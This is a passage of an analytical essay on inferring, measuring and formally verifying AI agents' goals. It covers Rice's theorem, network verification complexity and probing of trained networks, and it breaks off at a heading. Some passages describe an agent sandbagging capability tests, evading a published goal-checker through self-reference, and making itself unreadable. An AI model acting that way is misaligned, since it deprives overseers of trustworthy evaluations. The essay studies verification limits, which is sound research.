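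McGregor and colleagues' framework can't rank one reading above another, and they suspect that it will "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Dennett requires a goal to describe behaviour more briefly than a list of that behaviour does. This would exclude such a reading, since the test environment contains the whole policy. The theorem gives us no reason to believe that the planner is afraid of breaking a rule. But it does refute the idea that we could recognise an agent by finding some goal for which its behaviour is optimal, because every deterministic system would pass this test.

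### Watching the agent in other environments

Amin and Singh are more optimistic. They let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They call two reward functions equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment, and show that, for rewards attached to states, this happens exactly when you can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Rescaling and shifting each function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1 removes this ambiguity. For example, with three states, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 10) both become (0, 0, 1), while (0, 1, 2) becomes (0, ½, 1).

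The remaining ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and observing it in more can remove it. Suppose the agent's rewards in states A, B and C are 0, b and 1, where b is unknown and between 0 and 1. The observer gives the agent two buttons. One always takes it to B, and the other takes it to C with probability p and otherwise to A. The agent must stay where it arrives, so it will choose B if b is greater than p and the gamble if b is less. The observer can start with p = ½ and then set p to the middle of the remaining range after each choice. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials determine b to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can impose any transitions between a fixed set of states, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the rewards as fully as theory allows.

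Their method relies on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, so it must understand each new one, and its rewards must stay the same throughout. The rewards must also depend only on the state. This excludes the reward for obeying the table. It also excludes shaping, since the shaped reward for reaching C depended on where the agent came from. Even under these assumptions, a wholly indifferent agent might happen to behave like one that wants to be in C. Amin and Singh therefore don't require the method to give the right answer for indifferent agents.

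Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In one of their experiments, they asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in a grid. Some grids also contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. If we assume that the model acts optimally, we have to conclude that it values keys. Without that assumption, it may simply have been distracted, and we again face Armstrong and Mindermann's two unknowns.

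### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, one could ask how strongly its behaviour points to a given goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a measure of this on Dennett's idea that goals earn their place by predicting behaviour. Given a utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies describe agents that pursue U with varying competence and are otherwise unpredictable. The score of a policy π is

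MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | h) − log(1/n) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π* ranges over the most random policies just described. The sum is over the agent's decisions D, where h is what the agent has observed and n is the number of actions open to it. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than guessing at random does.

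In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent and gets an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50–50 guess. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

Suppose the agent starts in A and makes three decisions, one in each of the three rooms. A guesser gets all of them right with probability ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12. A model that perfectly pursues time in C gets them right with certainty, so the score for that goal is log 12, about 2.48, the highest possible. For the goal of spending time in A, the best model is an agent that avoids A and otherwise moves at random. It makes the same three moves with probability 1 × ½ × ½ = ¼, three times the guesser's probability, so the score is log 3, about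 1.10.

This second score is positive even though the agent avoids A. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it, because both are unlikely to happen by accident. They suggest making the score negative if the agent does worse than chance, which would make it −1.10 here. But this settles Armstrong and Mindermann's question by assuming that agents try to do well.

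The scores also don't distinguish between goals that fit the behaviour perfectly. Rewards of (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 2) all get log 12, and so does the reward for obeying the table. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a utility function defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by choosing in advance which variables the goal may concern and excluding the actions.

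All twelve fixed rules that the agent could follow in the three rooms are uniquely best for some reward on actions, but only five are uniquely best for some reward on rooms. Staying put everywhere isn't one of the five, because A would have to be better than B for the agent to stay in A, and B better than A for it to stay in B. Nor is any rule that moves the agent back and forth between two rooms, since it would do at least as well to stay in the better one. So if the partners agree that goals concern rooms, the claim that an agent has a goal can be false. They still have to choose the variables, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

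None of this separates a weak goal from weak abilities. An agent that reaches C in 60 per cent of runs may be doing its best with a bad map, or its goal may be weak. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in a 2025 study of language models. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method as estimating an agent's capabilities in controlled environments, then working out what it would do if it used them fully. The agent is fully committed if its abilities would take it to C in only 60 per cent of runs, but it is holding back if they would take it there in 90 per cent. According to Arghal and colleagues, the study found that goal-directedness was measurably different from performance and generalised across tasks.

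This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because it measures the agent's competence instead of assuming it. But a capability test is also a test of behaviour, so an agent can deliberately do badly on it. The agent will then seem more committed later, because its later results will look like the best it can do. Arghal and colleagues mention the risk that a system may fail an evaluation because failing serves some other goal.

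### How finely to state a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard object that even a good measure needs a precise goal to measure. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. In general, when one description of a goal adds a condition to another, it is hard to tell from behaviour which goal the agent is pursuing.

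An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the problem, although they use it to make a different point. Their agent crosses a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, which they widen from one square to four. As the region grows, the score for the true reward falls because more policies do well on that reward. But the score stays high when they search for the highest-scoring utility function. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fits the narrower goal of reaching just those squares better than it fits the agent's real goal.

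Amin and Singh's method could correct this mistake by closing off the nearest squares and watching where the agent goes. But it works only for differences that appear in the observer's list of states. If C is also the warmest room, the observer has to think of temperature before testing whether the agent wants warmth. The list quickly becomes unmanageable as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million kinds of room, each of which could have its own reward. A partner may choose to list only the features that matter to its business, but it has to decide which ones those are.

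Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection concerns goals that the agent can't influence. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse could. They conclude that a definition based on optimal behaviour makes every agent goal-directed towards every goal it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues' measure instead gives such goals a score of 0. But Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't care. Likewise, once somebody locks the door to C, the planner scores 0 for the goal of being in C, although it still stores a 1 for that room.

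They also imagine a mouse in a grid where every route ends in a black hole. If the mouse wants to end up there, it will succeed whatever it does, so its movements are no evidence of whether it wants to. The same could be true of a more ordinary goal. An agent that wants above all to stay in the building has no reason to act on that goal while the building has no exit. Its policy for the three rooms could be identical to the planner's, and a partner would learn of the other goal only after building a door to the street.

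## Does Rice's theorem rule out a proof?

Suppose the partners agree that an agent has the goal of being in C if it reaches C from any starting room and then stays there. One partner hands over a program, and the other has to find out whether it has this goal. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that no agent can reliably tell from source code whether an arbitrary other agent has a given property. The post suggests that an agent couldn't even blackmail another, because it couldn't find out how its target makes decisions. Other people on the forum disagreed, and their dispute is over the word "arbitrary".

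### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem applies to any behavioural property that is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it (*Rice's Theorem*, Grinnell College course notes). Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

Going to C and staying there meets both conditions. The planner does this, and a program that never moves doesn't. Any program that always returns the same actions as the planner also goes to C and stays there.

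The proof of Rice's theorem relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) derive Rice's theorem from this result by placing an arbitrary computation in front of a program that has the property in question.

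To apply this to the goal of being in C, we can take any program P and any input j, and write an agent that starts by running P on j. If P finishes, the agent discards the result and then behaves like the planner. If P never finishes, the agent never moves, so an agent that starts in A stays in A. The agent therefore has the goal of being in C exactly when P finishes on j. A goal-checker that was right about every agent could be used to determine whether any P finishes on any j, which would solve the halting problem.

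An agent that never moves succeeds at some goals, such as staying put. For these goals, the proof uses a combined agent that runs P first and then acts as an agent that lacks the goal, such as the planner. The combined agent stays put forever exactly when P never finishes, so the checker would again solve the halting problem.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct argument, in which an agent contains the checker and runs it on the agent's own code. If the checker returns "has the goal of being in C", the agent goes to A and stays there. Otherwise it goes to C, so the checker is wrong either way. The agent can obtain its own code because programmers can write programs that reproduce their own text. Publishing a goal-checker therefore gives other people what they need to write an agent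 that defeats it.

Some definitions of a goal are so weak that every program satisfies them, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such properties. For example, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is 0 everywhere. If we count a program that freezes as leaving its agent where it is, then every program has the property "optimal for some reward function", so a checker can return yes without reading the code.

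### One program and all programs

Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that has to be right about every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the planner goes to C, which took only a few lines of arithmetic. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem doesn't rule out a machine deciding the matter for a particular function. For any single program, either the procedure that always returns yes or the one that always returns no gives the right answer, but a partner needs a proof to know which.

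The same confusion appears in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which argues from the halting problem that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

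Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, so guaranteeing anything about the machine would require guaranteeing it for every program. CSER answered that designers could build the machine not to do this. That restriction would now be a serious limitation, because many AI agents routinely write and run code.

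But an agent can run arbitrary programs and still have a provable goal. Suppose the planner also runs programs for customers. Before each move, it runs a customer's program for one second, saves the program's progress, and then chooses its move as before. Given enough moves, it will finish any program that can finish. Nobody has a general method for predicting which programs will finish, but the proof that the planner goes to C is unchanged, because the customers' programs can't affect the routine that chooses the moves. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus, argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. This may well be true of this planner, but we can still prove where it will go.

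Some individual programs can't be verified, though. Suppose the partners have agreed to accept proofs in some formal system F, which includes ordinary arithmetic. An agent behaves like the planner, but before each move it also checks the next item in a list of all proofs in F. If it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1, it goes to A and stays there. If F is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent behaves exactly as the planner does. But proving in F that the agent always behaves like the planner would also prove in F that F is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

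So two agents can behave identically forever, with a proof in F that one of them goes to C and no such proof for the other. To get a proof, the partners could move to a stronger system, or the agent's owner could delete the search for contradictions without changing the agent's behaviour. Even when a goal is purely behavioural, whether anyone can prove it depends on how the code is written.

### Checkers that sometimes return "not shown"

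Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always returns a correct yes or no. It allows a sound checker, which returns either "shown" or "not shown" and is right whenever it returns "shown". A sound checker would also be complete if it returned "shown" for every program that has the property.

Programmers use sound but incomplete checkers every day. Grinnell College gives the example of the Java compiler, which rejects any program that might use a variable before giving it a value. No procedure can identify exactly the programs that do this, because the line that gives the variable its value may come after a loop that never ends. The compiler therefore rejects every program it can't verify, including some harmless ones. In one example, the variable gets its value only if a function called "alwaysTrue" returns true. The function always does, but the compiler still reports an error. The programmer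 can avoid the error by giving the variable a value on the first line.

A reply to the forum post mentions Idris and Coq, two programming languages whose checkers accept only programs that halt. These checkers also reject some programs that would halt, because they can't verify that they do. A checker can also require the agent to supply a proof with its code, so that the checker doesn't have to find one itself. This approach is known as proof-carrying code.

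Every sound checker rejects some honest agents. Suppose a checker returned "shown" for every program that behaves like the planner. We could then write an agent that runs the checker on itself, goes to A if the result is "shown", and otherwise behaves like the planner. If the result were "not shown", the agent would behave like the planner, which contradicts our assumption that the checker returns "shown" for all such programs. So the result must be "shown", and the agent goes to A. A checker that accepts every honest version of the planner therefore also accepts a dishonest one, so it isn't sound.

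This may not be a problem for an agent that wants its partner to believe it, because it can choose a program that both behaves as it intends and passes the check. An agent that intends to go to A can't do this, since a sound checker accepts no program that goes there. Rice's theorem is a greater obstacle when the agent doesn't cooperate. The target in the forum post's blackmail example would rather be unreadable, and can make itself unreadable by running a long, pointless computation before every decision. The theorem may also matter when an agent already exists as a neural network and nobody knows how to rewrite it in a form that passes.

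How much a partner can infer from "not shown" depends on how hard it is to pass. If any honest agent could pass with an afternoon's work, the partner can reasonably be suspicious of one that doesn't. But most honest agents will also fail if passing means rebuilding the agent from scratch.

### Properties of the code

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties. A checker can always determine from a program's code whether it contains the planner's rewards. Anyone who defines a goal as something stored inside the agent might therefore hope to avoid the theorem.

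But storing the rewards doesn't make the table a planner, since somebody could paste them in as a comment that the program never reads. The partner needs to know whether the stored rewards govern what the agent does. That depends on what happens when the program runs, so the halting problem applies again.

Suppose an agent contains both the table and the planner. It starts by looking up its moves in the table, and between moves it runs a few more steps of P on j. If P ever finishes, the agent switches permanently to the planner. The agent behaves the same way whether or not P finishes, but it acts on its rewards at some point if and only if P finishes on j. Even if the partner knew everything the agent would ever do, the partner would have no general method for finding out whether the agent ever acts on its rewards.

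This property is structural, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Grinnell College gives a simpler example of an undecidable property that the theorem doesn't cover: whether a machine ever writes a 0 on its tape.

Logicians have also proven general theorems about how programs compute, called intensional versions of Rice's theorem. Andrea Asperti's 2008 version concerns sets of programs he called complexity cliques (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022). If a program belongs to such a set, so does every other program with the same behaviour whose running time grows at the same rate with input size. Asperti's result implies that no procedure can correctly classify all programs by how their running time grows. This rules out a general procedure for telling planning from looking things up by how much longer an agent takes to decide in a larger building.

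In *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, Moyen and Simonsen (2019) prove a general result about classes of programs and apply it to the time and memory that programs use. They also weaken the requirement that a property be behavioural. Roughly, a set of programs is "partially extensional" if it includes every program that computes some particular function, even if it includes other programs too. If a checker never rejects an honest version of the planner, the programs it accepts form such a set. In a 2021 conference paper, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang extend Rice's theorem to logical invariants, which are statements that hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. One invariant of the planner is that the action about to be returned has the largest total.

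These results also concern methods that must work for every program. They don't stop anyone from proving that the planner's rewards govern its actions, since anyone can read the line of code that compares the totals. In this respect, structural goals are in the same position as behavioural ones.

### Finite machines

The proof of Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed range of inputs, trying every input can in principle settle any question about its behaviour. The agent in the three rooms has only three inputs to try. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try in practice.

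In Scientific Reports, Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that are certain to halt, so that questions about their behaviour become decidable. Halting is enough only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Suppose an agent receives a whole number n and runs P on j for n steps. It goes to A if P has finished by then, and to C if it hasn't. This agent halts on every input, but it goes to C on every input exactly when P never finishes. Melo and colleagues work out in detail the case of a neural network with L bits of input. This network has only 2^L possible inputs, but they acknowledge that checking them all is intractable.

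In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finite systems don't escape undecidability. The objection is based on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot proved this by writing out a program's run as a finite grid, with one row for each step, so that a certain sentence is true of some finite grid exactly when the program halts.

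As Gumbau Mezquita says, Rice's theorem leaves each fixed finite system decidable. The theorem matters to a partner that wants a guarantee covering every building or computer the agent might be in, but not to one concerned with a particular building. Some guarantees about every building are still easy to prove. For example, an agent that keeps going right until it can't will reach the right-hand end of a row of rooms, however many there are.

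### The cost of checking a network

A finite system can be checked by trying every input, but there are better methods for neural networks. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output 0 if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once we fix which units output 0, the network is a linear function, and it is easy to check whether a linear function ever exceeds a limit. The difficulty is the number of combinations to check, which for 300 units could be as high as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

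Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. We can quickly check whether a given input makes the network misbehave by running the network on it. But every known method that is guaranteed to find such an input, if one exists, takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several related results, including one about a simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the worst case, verifying even simple properties of these transformers takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

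Großmann notes that such results don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Rice's theorem has the same limit. The results concern the hardest networks of each size, while an agent that wants to pass verification can offer one that is easy to verify.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies Katz's result and Rice's theorem to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound and complete and also run in a reasonable time, and that the problem is undecidable for networks that can carry out any computation. Agarwal adds that today's language models can't do this, because their context and numerical precision are limited, so only the result about running time applies to them.

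Agarwal also reports an experiment that trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verification method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. It certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the input square. For the whole square, it could show only that the output was at least 0.0002.

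This seems to show only that interval bound propagation is a weak method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. Each ReLU divides the square along one straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and an ordinary computer could check every corner almost instantly. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it.

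### Running an agent and reading its code

Several of the impossibility results concern a verifier that can run the agent but can't look inside it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes an agent whose context, the text it has in view, is a string of fixed length that changes at each step. The agent goes through every possible context exactly once before returning to the start. With two symbols and contexts of length three, it could do this by reading round the loop 00010111, in which each of the eight possible contexts appears once. The agent is safe because it only makes one kind of request, but a verifier that can only watch has to see every context before it can be sure. With two symbols and contexts of length 100, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

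A verifier that reads the agent's description may do much better. For example, if only one line of the code makes requests, and that line always makes the permitted one, the agent is safe in every context. But such a shortcut may not exist. *Pandora's Toolbox* also considers a verifier that reads the description and simulates the agent. This verifier needs only moderate memory, but the simulation may still take exponentially many rounds.

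Agarwal argues that no fast and sound verifier can be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a stored threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier that can read the threshold needs no tests. Gumbau Mezquita claims that for any given practical verifier, some evolving system will evade it. This claim depends on a similar restriction, because those verifiers have access only to the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Neither argument applies to partners that show each other their code.

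### Limited horizons and agents that change themselves

Nayebi's preprint *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contrasts an undecidable problem with a decidable one. It is about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and let people shut it down. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something forbidden. The proof uses an agent that idles while it runs a program P and does the forbidden thing if P finishes.

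The problem becomes decidable if the verifier checks only a limited number of steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and claims that a randomised procedure can solve it quickly. The claim seems too strong as stated, because it requires the probability of a violation to be exactly 0. Suppose an agent randomly sets each of the 300 variables in a logical formula to true or false, and breaks a rule only if the formula comes out true. To determine whether it could ever break the rule, we have to determine whether any of the 2³⁰⁰ settings makes the formula true. This is satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. No fast randomised algorithm for it is known, and finding one would be a major discovery.

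A partner can safely make a weaker, statistical claim. If it watches 3,000 independent runs and sees no violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation is below about 1 in 1,000 per run. That may be good enough for a shipment, but it is not a proof. It also covers only the steps within the limit, so an agent that plans to leave C on the day after the limit will pass.

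Over a longer period, an agent may also rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes some safe programs unsafe, Gumbau Mezquita proves, no procedure can decide for every program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status after the change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

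Rice's theorem concerns all programs, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent that changes itself. Suppose the planner adds a new room with a reward of 0 to the left-hand end of its map every day. Its policy changes each day to include a move for the new room, but the best move is still "right" everywhere except in C, and a short proof by induction shows that this will be true on every later day. A partner may be able to get a guarantee that covers the changes a particular agent allows itself, but it can't expect one that survives any change an agent might make to itself.

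### Alignment as behaviour

The definitions in these papers' proofs concern behaviour, although most of the papers are about alignment or safety and people often describe an aligned system as one with the right goals. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of functions that a program might compute, since "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". Agarwal's alignment score depends only on a system's inputs and outputs. Nayebi designs agents with explicit utility functions, but the undecidability result concerns whether an agent ever does something forbidden. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a machine will cause harm.

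Melo and colleagues come closest to asking about goals. They introduce their problem by saying that a network might learn its own objective during training and pursue it after deployment. In their proof, though, a system is aligned if a "judge" function approves its output for every input. They point out that designers can guarantee this by adding a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts.

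In the three-room example, suppose the filter surrounds a planner that stores a reward of 1 for A. The judge approves only "right" in A, "right" in B and "stay" in C, and the filter substitutes the approved move whenever the planner chooses another. The whole system goes to C from every room, so it is aligned by Melo and colleagues' definition, and it has the goal of being in C by the definition the partners agreed on. But the planner inside still computes the best route to A. If a merger copied the planner's rewards into a new agent without the filter, the new agent would go to A.

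## Can a goal be found inside the code or the weights?

A partner that wants to copy the filtered planner's rewards into a new agent can't judge them by the planner's behaviour, so it has to find the goal inside the planner. On the representational account, this goal exists as a component of the planner, just as the temperature setting is a component of a thermostat.

### Three tests for a component

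To prove that a component is the goal of being in C, we have to show that it represents being in C, that the agent uses it to choose actions, and that changing it to represent another outcome makes the agent pursue that outcome instead.

The planner passes all three tests. It stores a 1 beside C. The routine that compares actions reads the stored rewards, and moving the 1 changes where the agent goes, whichever room it is in.

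| Room with the 1 | Move in A | Move in B | Move in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | left | left |
| B | right | stay | left |
| C | right | right | stay |

These nine entries cover every position of the 1 and every room, so working them out proves that the 1 sets the agent's destination.

The table fails because none of its entries represents being in C. Changing its entry for B from "right" to "left" changes the agent's behaviour but doesn't give the agent a new destination. An agent that starts in A now moves back and forth between A and B forever. In a row of a hundred rooms, sending the agent to the opposite end takes one edit to the planner but a hundred edits to the table.

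It isn't enough for a program to store rewards that it never reads, like those pasted into the table as a comment. A programmer could accidentally make the planner's rewards go unread by having it work out its three moves once, save them and look them up from then on. The 1 would still be in memory beside C, but moving it to A would not change the planner's moves. Similarly, reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding some of its actions, which shapes the weights, but the finished network may not store the reward anywhere.

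It is also not enough that changing a component changes behaviour. If the program has a tamper alarm that stops the agent whenever somebody edits its memory, moving the 1 to A will stop the agent instead of sending it to A.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

These tests are easy to apply to the planner because its programmer labelled the parts. For a machine without labels, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a formal test of whether we can read its internal states as the beliefs of a rational agent. The machine updates its internal state with each input, and its output depends only on that state.

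They compare the machine with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent receives sensor readings but can't see the "hidden" state of its surroundings. The POMDP specifies how each action changes the hidden state, how likely each reading is, and what reward each action earns in each hidden state. An interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state m of the machine a belief, which gives a probability for each hidden state.

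The machine has to meet two conditions. When it takes action a and receives reading s, its new internal state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule gives:

b′(h′) = Σ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / Σ κ(h″, s | h, a) b(h).

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and κ(h′, s | h, a) is the probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and reading s. The upper sum is over h, and the lower over both h and h″. The machine must also output the best action for its current belief, a condition that Biehl and Virgo write as ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

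Their example uses a POMDP with two hidden states, which Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, and they read it as the probability of hidden state 1. When m is 0, the machine takes action 1. The POMDP specifies that this makes both hidden states equally likely at the next step, and that a reading of 1 then has a probability of 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2. If the reading is 1, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of

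(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 1/4.

The machine's own rule for this case replaces m with 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, which is also 1/4 when m is 0. Biehl and Virgo report that the check for all other values is tedious but succeeds. Sondik had already shown that the actions are optimal.

If a machine passes, it provably acts as an ideal Bayesian agent with those beliefs and rewards would. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, so the proof doesn't depend on the machine's real surroundings, and the planner passes even in the building with crossed wires.

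But the table passes Biehl and Virgo's test too. Its internal state is the current room, which we can read as certainty about being in that room. The layout then predicts the next reading, and every saved move is optimal for the rewards (0, 0, 1). Biehl and Virgo treat the rewards as part of the interpretation, so the machine need not store them, and the test can't show that a goal is a component of the machine.

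Passing also doesn't show that an interpretation is the only one that fits. Other rewards still make the same three moves optimal, and we can also vary the beliefs. Suppose the hidden states include whether a lamp in C is on, which the sensor doesn't detect. We can then interpret the table as being certain that the lamp is on and wanting to be in its light. Every belief still updates correctly, because the sensor readings give no information about the lamp.

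The test also requires exact Bayesian updating, which would exclude any network that has learned only an approximation.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that allows for imperfect agents, but it concerns only the world model. Their agents receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. An observer offers an agent two incompatible goals, either of which will do, and sees which one it pursues. A competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each state. If the true probability is P, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

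√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For a perfect agent that can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate of a probability of 1/2 is off by at most about 0.07.

This proof takes the goal as given, so a partner can't use it to predict what an agent will pursue when left to itself. The proof also uses only the agent's policy, so a table with a good move for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner. The theorem therefore doesn't show where in a network the world model is, or whether any separate part holds it.

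### Maps and plans in trained networks

Researchers who look for such parts often start with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that went after useless keys. The model read a grid as text, reasoned, and chose one move at a time. A probe had to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing from the model's activations just before it began to reason.

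On 11-by-11 grids the probe got 76 per cent of the squares right. A simpler probe that could only take weighted sums of the activations got 39 per cent right, which suggests that the model doesn't encode the map in a simple form. The decoded maps were blurred, but even on the largest grids the probe's best guess for the goal's position was less than two squares off on average.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 per cent on average would have been correct on the decoded map. Some of this agreement may be chance, since often two of the four possible moves are equally good. Still, it suggests many of the mistakes came from a bad map rather than a weak goal. The researchers also used another probe to predict the next ten moves. From activations after the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 66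 per cent of the time. From earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The prompt had told the model where the goal was, so it isn't surprising that the model represented that square. A model asked only to describe the grid would presumably represent it too. The probes found something like the planner's map, with one square marked, but nothing like the 1 beside C.

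They also didn't explain why the model tended to pick up keys. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a partner that found only the goal in the prompt would have missed an association that affects where the model goes.

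To test whether the map affected the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with those from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or for the last token before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the result does little to locate a goal. Arghal and colleagues call establishing a causal link an open challenge.

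However, a layer may matter even if changing it alone doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose the planner keeps two copies of its rewards and uses the larger number for each room. Replacing the 1 with 0 in only one copy doesn't change the agent's behaviour, even though the program reads both copies before every move. The agent loses its goal only if someone edits both.

Bush, Chung and colleagues had more success with a smaller network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box stuck. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, and its designers gave it no explicit world model.

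Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might track which way a box would next leave each square, if one ever would, and how the player would next enter it. Simple probes could predict both from the 32 numbers that each layer holds for a square, and did much better than probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait for five steps, as we would expect if the network was using the time to plan.

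They then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network took the short one by default. They added the pattern that their probe associated with "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the first step of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent with random patterns of similar size. In levels where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

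So the plans nearly pass all three tests for a component: they represent a route, the network uses them, and changing them usually changes the route as expected. But a plan is different from the goal it serves. Bush and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route, so in successful trials the boxes still ended up on the targets. A closer equivalent to moving the planner's 1 from C to A would be making the Sokoban network push the boxes somewhere else and plan its routes accordingly.

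### Searching for a hidden objective

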